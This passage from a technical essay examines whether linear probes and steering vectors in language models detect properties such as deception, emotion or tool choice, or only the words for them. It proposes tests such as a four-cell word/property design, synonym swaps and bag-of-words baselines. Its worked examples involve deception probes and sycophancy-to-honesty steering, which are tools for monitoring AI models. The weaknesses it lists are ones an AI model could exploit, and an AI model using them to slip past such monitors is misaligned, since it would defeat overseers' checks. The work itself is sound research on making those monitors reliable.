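The comparison still favours the clue vector because it used the layer and strength that suited that vector best. The paper reports that tuning the embedding difference separately gave poor results throughout, but it injected that vector only at the layers used for the others and did not test it by altering the input word. The results do show that an embedding difference is a poor substitute for an activation difference in the middle layers, but they do not show that the clue vector contains no trace of a word. At the last token, the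 model is about to answer "clinic", so the vector may partly encode that answer.

The paper's method also loses some of its advantage when the target property is honesty. To steer from sycophancy to honesty, the paper had to turn off its filter for near-synonyms, because the filter removed legitimate clues such as "truthful". The resulting lists come close to naming the property. The paper compares this steering vector with no steering and with Panickssery and colleagues' method, but not with an embedding difference, so the experiment closest to a deception probe lacks that baseline.

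### Splitting off the word the model is about to write

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether a direction encodes more than an upcoming word. They studied models that call a tool by writing its name, such as get_weather. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. They then subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering direction. Adding this direction at the last layer switched the model's call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of 210 test cases, depending on the model.

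The direction might do this only by raising the score of the tool's name. Wu and colleagues therefore built a baseline, the output direction, from the model's output weights, the vectors it uses to score each candidate next token. The output direction is the equivalent of the embedding difference for a word the model is about to write rather than one it has already read.

They then split each steering direction into the part along the output directions of all 15 tools and the remainder. At each layer they tested in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, they steered with the remainder alone, rescaled to the original length. At the middle layers where the full steering direction had its largest advantage over the output direction, the remainder kept 92–100% of the full direction's successes. At the last layer, the remainder changed at most two of the 210 calls, about as few as a random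 vector did.

The result at the last layer is almost guaranteed mathematically. No later layers remain, so a direction can change the next token only through the output weights, and the projection has removed the relevant ones. The middle layers provide stronger evidence because the direction still worked there after the projection. Wu and colleagues chose those layers using the same requests they evaluated, but the steering direction still beat the output direction when they held out a different request.

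The remainder may still carry information about words. Later layers can turn many directions into a higher score for get_weather, so the remainder may contain the tool's name in a form those layers have not yet converted. The example requests also contain related words, since people who want a forecast write about weather. A separate text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the activations did.

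Other tests count against the vocabulary explanation. Rebuilding the averages from paraphrased requests left steering almost unchanged. Among airline tools, which all share a topic, steering still worked in 52% of cases on Gemma 3 4B and 44% on Qwen 3 4B.

On another set of real tools, however, the direction encoded something broader than the tool. The set had three tools in each of five domains, such as finance. Wu and colleagues replaced each tool's average with its domain's average and got the same successes and failures in all three models. Steering between two tools in the same domain never worked in the cases they sampled. The projection test would not have revealed this, because it removes only the part of a direction that lies along the chosen words and leaves any broader feature that the examples share, which in a deception probe could be blame.

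## Testing sentences where the word and the property come apart

Even with held-out words or projected embeddings, the test sentences still contain a word for the deceit they describe. To separate the word from the property, a researcher needs sentences that contain only the word and others that have only the property.

### Four kinds of sentence

A sentence may or may not contain the word "deceptive", and may or may not involve deception, which gives four cells. The table shows the score each cell would get from a probe that responds only to the word, one that responds only to deception, and one that responds to both. For the mixed probe, suppose that the word adds 3.5 to the score and deception adds 0.9, as in the earlier worked example with 200 sentences.

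| Cell | Sentence | Word probe | Deception probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and property | The clerk was deceptive about the sale. | 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Word only | The clerk was not deceptive about the sale. | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Property only | The clerk said the cellar was dry, although he had pumped it out that morning. | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | The clerk said the cellar was damp, because he had pumped it out that morning. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

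The mixed probe has an AUROC of 0.75 over all four cells, but this can obscure its failure on the word-only and property-only sentences. When only those two cells are compared, its AUROC is 0, the same as the word probe's, because it ranks the denial above the lie. The deception probe has an AUROC of 1 on the same comparison.

The cells also show the size of each effect. Adding the word raises the mixed score by 3.5 whether or not the clerk deceives anyone, and adding the deception raises it by 0.9 whether or not the word is there. Real scores won't be this consistent, so a researcher would average the two differences for the word and, separately, the two for the property.

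Half of these sentences contain no swapped word, so the test does not work for a probe that reads its activation at that word. The researcher needs a reading position that sentences in all four cells have, such as the full stop, and should also train the probe there.

Negation is the easiest way to fill the word-only cell, but a probe could pass a test made entirely of negated sentences by treating "not" as a sign of honesty. "Was the clerk deceptive about the sale?" and "The word 'deceptive' has nine letters" contain the word without the property and don't use "not". Small models seem able to process simple negation, since Tigges and colleagues' sentiment score changed sign at negated words in GPT2-small. A probe's failure on this cell is therefore hard to attribute to the model.

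Sentences without a word for deception can also vary in how blameworthy the act is, which is hard to do with single words. "The clerk told his wife he was working late, then went home to light the candles on her cake" describes a deception that few people would condemn. "The clerk was cruel to the customer" describes blameworthy behavior without deception. If the probe scores the second sentence higher than the first, it has probably learned the shared residue.

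A stricter version uses the same words for the lie and the honest statement:

- The clerk said the roof was sound before he found the leak.
- The clerk found the leak before he said the roof was sound.

In the first sentence the clerk makes an honest mistake, and in the second he lies. Replacing "before" with "after" reverses both labels. Across the resulting four sentences, every word appears equally often under each label, both overall and as the final word. No probe that adds up a fixed weight for each word can separate them, so a probe that separates them must use something the model has computed from the order of events. A low score is harder to interpret, since a small model might not compute the order at all.

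### Swapping in a synonym

The synonym check edits the same sentence in two ways. Replacing "deceptive" with "misleading" more or less keeps the property, while replacing it with "honest" removes it. A deception probe's score should change much more when the replacement is "honest".

We can estimate how much more for a difference-of-means probe trained on K word pairs. Swapping a trained word for its opposite moves the score by |q|² + ρ²/K, the margin from the held-out test, where q is what all the pairs share and ρ is the typical length of the word-specific residue. Suppose half of each pair's residue comes from the word for deception and half from the word for honesty, and the synonym's own residue is perpendicular to the probe direction. Swapping in the synonym then lowers the score by ρ²/(2K), and the ratio of the two movements is

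ratio = 2 + 2K|q|²/ρ²

With |q| = 1 and ρ = 3, the ratio is 2.2 for one training pair, 4 for nine pairs and about 24 for a hundred. It never falls below 2, even if q is zero and the probe has learned only the training words, because the opposite-word swap removes one trained word and adds another, while the synonym swap only removes one. Finding that the opposite moves the score twice as far as the synonym is therefore no evidence that the probe detects deception.

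The synonym also has to replace a word from the training set. If neither "misleading" nor "two-faced" was in the training data, swapping one for the other will barely change even a poor probe's score, because the residues of unrelated words are almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. The test should compare scores, not whole activations. Ait Hou and Hwa found that a shared word produces more overlap between neurons than a shared meaning, which suggests that swapping synonyms will change the activations considerably however good the probe is.

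Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, ran a similar check with whole sentences, aiming to flag risky questions that cancer patients send to an AI assistant. They worked with oncologists to define scales from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and the sensitivity of the topic. Their probes used text embeddings, which a separate model produces by turning each question into a single vector, so the results don't cover token embeddings or activations inside a chat model.

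On the sensitivity scale, changing a question's grade moved the score only 1.9 times as far as paraphrasing the question on the same topic, and moved it in the expected direction in 78% of cases. A question's topic explained 81% of the variance in the sensitivity score, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency.

The training pairs probably account for much of this. For medical urgency, 79% of the high-grade training questions had a low-grade partner on the same topic, and for psychological urgency 54% did. For sensitivity none did, and Řeháček and colleagues subtracted a general average of low-grade questions from most of them. Those low-grade questions were administrative, such as where to go for screening. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that the probe learned to tell clinical questions from administrative ones. They attribute this to the pairs and don't claim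 that no direction for sensitivity exists. The scale also grades the subject matter, so some dependence on topic is legitimate.

### Emotions described without emotion words

The largest tests of the property-only cell concern emotion. *Whether, Not Which* used 96 short scenes written by a clinical psychologist, covering eight emotions, each in three topics. None of the scenes names an emotion, describes a character's inner state or uses a stock phrase for a feeling. One grief scene shows a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from the widow's seat. Each scene has a neutral counterpart on the same topic.

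The study trained linear probes on activations from the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models and one Gemma model. Probes that separated emotional scenes from neutral ones reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models within the first 9% to 38% of the layers.

Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. The table compares results for this task on the scenes and on 80 crowdsourced texts that name the emotion, such as "I was devastated". The last two columns give AUROCs for probes trained on one kind of text and tested on the other.

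| Model | Layer where detection saturates | Eight emotions, named | Eight emotions, not named | Trained on named, tested on not named | Trained on not named, tested on named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
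| Gemma 9B instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

*Whether, Not Which* argues that the detection result refutes the idea that emotion representations in language models only track emotion words. That seems right for the activations, which must contain something about the scenes besides emotion words. But a probe trained on emotion words might not find it. The detection probes were trained on the scenes themselves, so they could not learn to rely on a word like "devastated".

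The column for probes trained on named emotions and tested on unnamed ones is closer to the problem with one-word pairs. Those probes drop 6 to 19 points from their near-perfect scores on text that names the emotion, and the smallest models show the largest drops. But the probes still transfer well, and a probe that detected only the emotion words could not have scored 0.8 or 0.9 on scenes that contain none of them.

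In every model, probes trained on the scenes transferred better to the crowdsourced texts than the reverse, by 1.5 to 11.5 points. The study's explanation is that the scenes carry a purer emotion signal. But part of the gap may arise because emotions are easier to classify in texts that name them. If we subtract each transfer score from the score of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of text, the gap shrinks to between 0.4 and 6.3 points, and is under one point in three of the four larger models.

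The models also seem to use emotion words as a shortcut. The study switched off one attention layer at a time in the instruction-tuned Llama 1B and counted the layers whose removal cut the model's accuracy at naming the emotion by more than 20%. Of the 16 layers, one met this threshold for texts that name the emotion, and 12 met it for the scenes. In the 8B and 9B models, at most one layer met it for either kind of text.

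The study includes no text in which an emotion word appears but nobody feels an emotion, such as "The word 'furious' has seven letters", so we can't tell how strongly a probe trained on named emotions responds to the word alone.

### Checking the scenes for leftover vocabulary

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) extended the same design to 480 texts. It contains 192 emotional scenes across six topics, 192 neutral counterparts, 48 milder emotional scenes, and 48 vivid descriptions with no emotional stakes, such as one of a lathe cutting brass.

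Each neutral text has the same setting, people and objects as its emotional partner. In one pair, a father looks over papers about his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version his brother has secretly emptied the account, and in the neutral version the balance has grown by four percent. The two texts have 82 and 81 words.

Keeman then ran three ready-made text classifiers on the collection. VADER, which scores sentiment from a list of positive and negative words, distinguished the emotional scenes from their neutral partners. None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words it found names an emotion; they include "death", "died", "wrong" and "approved". Its scores also had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions, with the rage scenes slightly positive and the amazement scenes negative.

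The emotional scenes contained slightly fewer emotion-linked words (6.0%) than the neutral ones (7.1%), according to the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links about 14,000 words to emotions. A neural classifier that takes context into account detected that the scenes were emotional, but identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of cases, compared with 82.5% for texts that name the emotion.

These checks support the claim that the scenes contain no emotion words. They don't rule out a classifier separating the scenes from their partners by vocabulary, and the VADER result suggests that one could. In the college-fund pair, "withdrawal" and "zero" occur only in the emotional version, and "deposits" and "grown" only in the neutral one. Ready-made tools give such words little weight, but a probe trained on the scenes can give them any weight.

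A better check would be to train a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, on the scenes and their neutral partners, then test it on a topic left out of training. This would show how much of the difference between the two is vocabulary that carries over to new situations.

### What early saturation could mean

*Whether, Not Which* interprets the perfect scores in early layers as a sign that the models detect emotional significance first and identify the particular emotion later. That is possible, since noticing that something has gone badly wrong is simpler than telling grief from terror.

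The result would look much the same if the probes were detecting situational vocabulary. If each topic's scenes share words such as "urn" and "funeral", a probe could learn these words from some scenes and recognise them in the rest. The probes take their activations at the colon after "Answer" at the end of the prompt, but by layer 3 of Llama 8B, attention has had three opportunities to carry information about earlier words there. Li and Subramani's probes also identified individual words most accurately in the early layers.

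The study did rule out that the probe was just detecting vivid writing. It used the trained probe to score 24 detailed but unemotional narratives, similar to the emotional scenes in length and sentence structure. Their average probability of being emotional was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. But narratives like these also lack the words that go with loss and betrayal, so the probe could still be detecting those words.

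One way to separate the explanations is to use harder neutral texts, such as a catalogue entry for an urn or a funeral director's invoice, which contain the vocabulary of grief without expressing grief. If the early layers depend on vocabulary, their scores should fall on these texts, and detection should saturate at a deeper layer. Once a layer reaches an AUROC of 1.000, the metric also can't show any improvement in later layers.

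### What word counts can do

A bag-of-words baseline measures how well a classifier can do on a dataset using vocabulary alone. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, explains why this simple tool is useful. The baseline gives each word a single weight, so a researcher can see which words matter, delete them and test again. If the baseline scores nearly perfectly, a high score on that dataset is not evidence of sophisticated inference.

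The baseline is uninformative on the trained one-word pairs, but it is useful on ordinary text and on the four cells, where some words occur under both labels. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests relied heavily on surface cues, and that classifiers based on short word sequences did about as well as the probes on data like the training data. In an example more favourable to probes, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-statistics classifier on the same synthetic conversations as its probe, and the classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

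Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, went further by finding the 50 single words that best predicted each label and discarding every test example that contained any of them. They also built a test set in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabulary. Their baseline was a logistic regression on counts of words and two-word phrases, with more weight given to rarer ones.

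Lee and Kondor trained the probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used a linear map to transfer it to a 3-billion-parameter one without any labels from the smaller model. The table gives AUROCs.

| Property | Method | Ordinary test | Without the 50 words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Word counts | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
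| Toxicity | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | Word counts | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |

On sentiment, the word-count classifier lost 14 points without the 50 words, while the probe lost only 2. Lee and Kondor attribute the probe's advantage to negation, sarcasm and other ways words combine.

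The filter disadvantages the word-count classifier more than the probe, though, because the 50 words are the ones whose counts predict best. The probe could depend on other words. A fairer test would also remove the words that raise or lower the probe's score, found by comparing sentences with and without each word. The probe's small loss is still evidence against it relying on the most obvious sentiment words.

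For jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), removing the 50 words removed every positive example. Every attempt in the test set used that vocabulary, so the property-only cell was empty, as it is in a set of one-word pairs. On the similar-vocabulary test, the word-count classifier beat the probe. Word counts still reached 0.71 to 0.83 on that test, so Lee and Kondor can't be right that it eliminates lexical shortcuts entirely.

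### Misleading questions

Another way to separate word and property is to write text whose wording suggests the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent* for requests to AI assistants that can use tools. Their probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. The probes were scored as correct on a request only if they got all three right.

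On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes were 92.5% to 94.8% accurate in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three text-only classifiers, two based on word and letter sequences and one on text embeddings, were 83.3% to 86.0% accurate.

Choo and colleagues then tested the probes and text classifiers on 220 misleading requests. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live stock check, but the request already contains the answer. Accuracy fell to 58.2–62.3% for the probes and 35.9–38.6% for the text classifiers. The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from roughly 7–9 points to 20–24 points.

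So the probes used more than the cues available to the text classifiers, but they also lost 30 to 34 points, and much of that loss may be due to misleading words. How much the labels depend on wording varies by question type. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on misleading requests was 97% for whether a request changes something in the world, 73% for whether it needs outside information and 67% for whether it needs processing. Choo and colleagues define the first property by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" counts as only looking even if the user means to book. Under that definition, a probe that detects the verb is detecting the labeled property.

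Choo and colleagues used language models to write and screen the misleading requests, and kept those with an identifiable misleading cue. The set therefore differs from the ordinary test in style as well as in cues. Each request could have a twin without the cue, such as one where the report is called "Cable List". If accuracy on the twins stayed near 93%, the misleading cues would explain the loss. If accuracy fell on the twins too, the new style would explain part of it.

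### When a rewritten test fails for another reason

The same uncertainty affects every test that replaces the word with a description. A story about a lie is longer than "The clerk was deceptive about the sale", describes different events and is written in a different style. In the emotion study, the texts that name an emotion are crowdsourced first-person reports, while the scenes are third-person narratives written by a psychologist. A probe that does poorly on such stories may have learned the word rather than the property, or it may only work on short, plain sentences.

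A change of style can also shift all the scores past the probe's cut-off without changing their order. This lowers accuracy but not AUROC, so the researcher should report the AUROC computed on the stories alone.

A researcher can measure the word's effect without changing the style by appending either "It was a deceptive sale" or "It was a quick sale" to a story about a clerk who hides a flood. Both versions have the same deception and style, so a large difference in score mostly reflects the word. Some of the difference could be legitimate, because an explicit label removes any doubt about what happened. To check this, the researcher can repeat the test with a story in which the clerk is honest and a bystander wrongly calls the sale deceptive.

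Training a new probe on the stories narrows down why the old one failed. If the new probe also fails on held-out stories, the activations at that layer and position may not contain the property in a linearly readable form. If it succeeds, the property was linearly readable and the old direction missed it. Lexical residue or a difference in style could explain the miss, and the word-adding test helps tell them apart.

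Deciding which words to exclude also takes judgement. "The clerk hid the flood damage from the buyer" contains none of the eight words in the running example, but "hid" is a strong hint. Keeman's rules ban the name of the emotion, its synonyms, words derived from them and phrases such as "lost his temper". A longer list makes the test stricter, but it also makes the remaining stories more indirect, so a failure is more likely to mean that the model did not understand the story. *Whether, Not Which* acknowledges that no independent panel of readers confirmed which emotion each scene conveys.

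A researcher who finds that a probe relies on the word can use the four cells as training data. Let a₁₁ be the average activation when both word and property are present, a₁₀ for the word only, a₀₁ for the property only and a₀₀ for neither. The direction

d = ½[(a₁₁ − a₁₀) + (a₀₁ − a₀₀)]

cancels whatever the word adds equally with and without the property. It doesn't cancel cues that come with the new sentences. If every word-only sentence contains "not", d will partly point away from "not", and if every lie in the stories includes "although", d will partly point towards "although". The researcher then needs new test sentences that fill the four cells in other ways.
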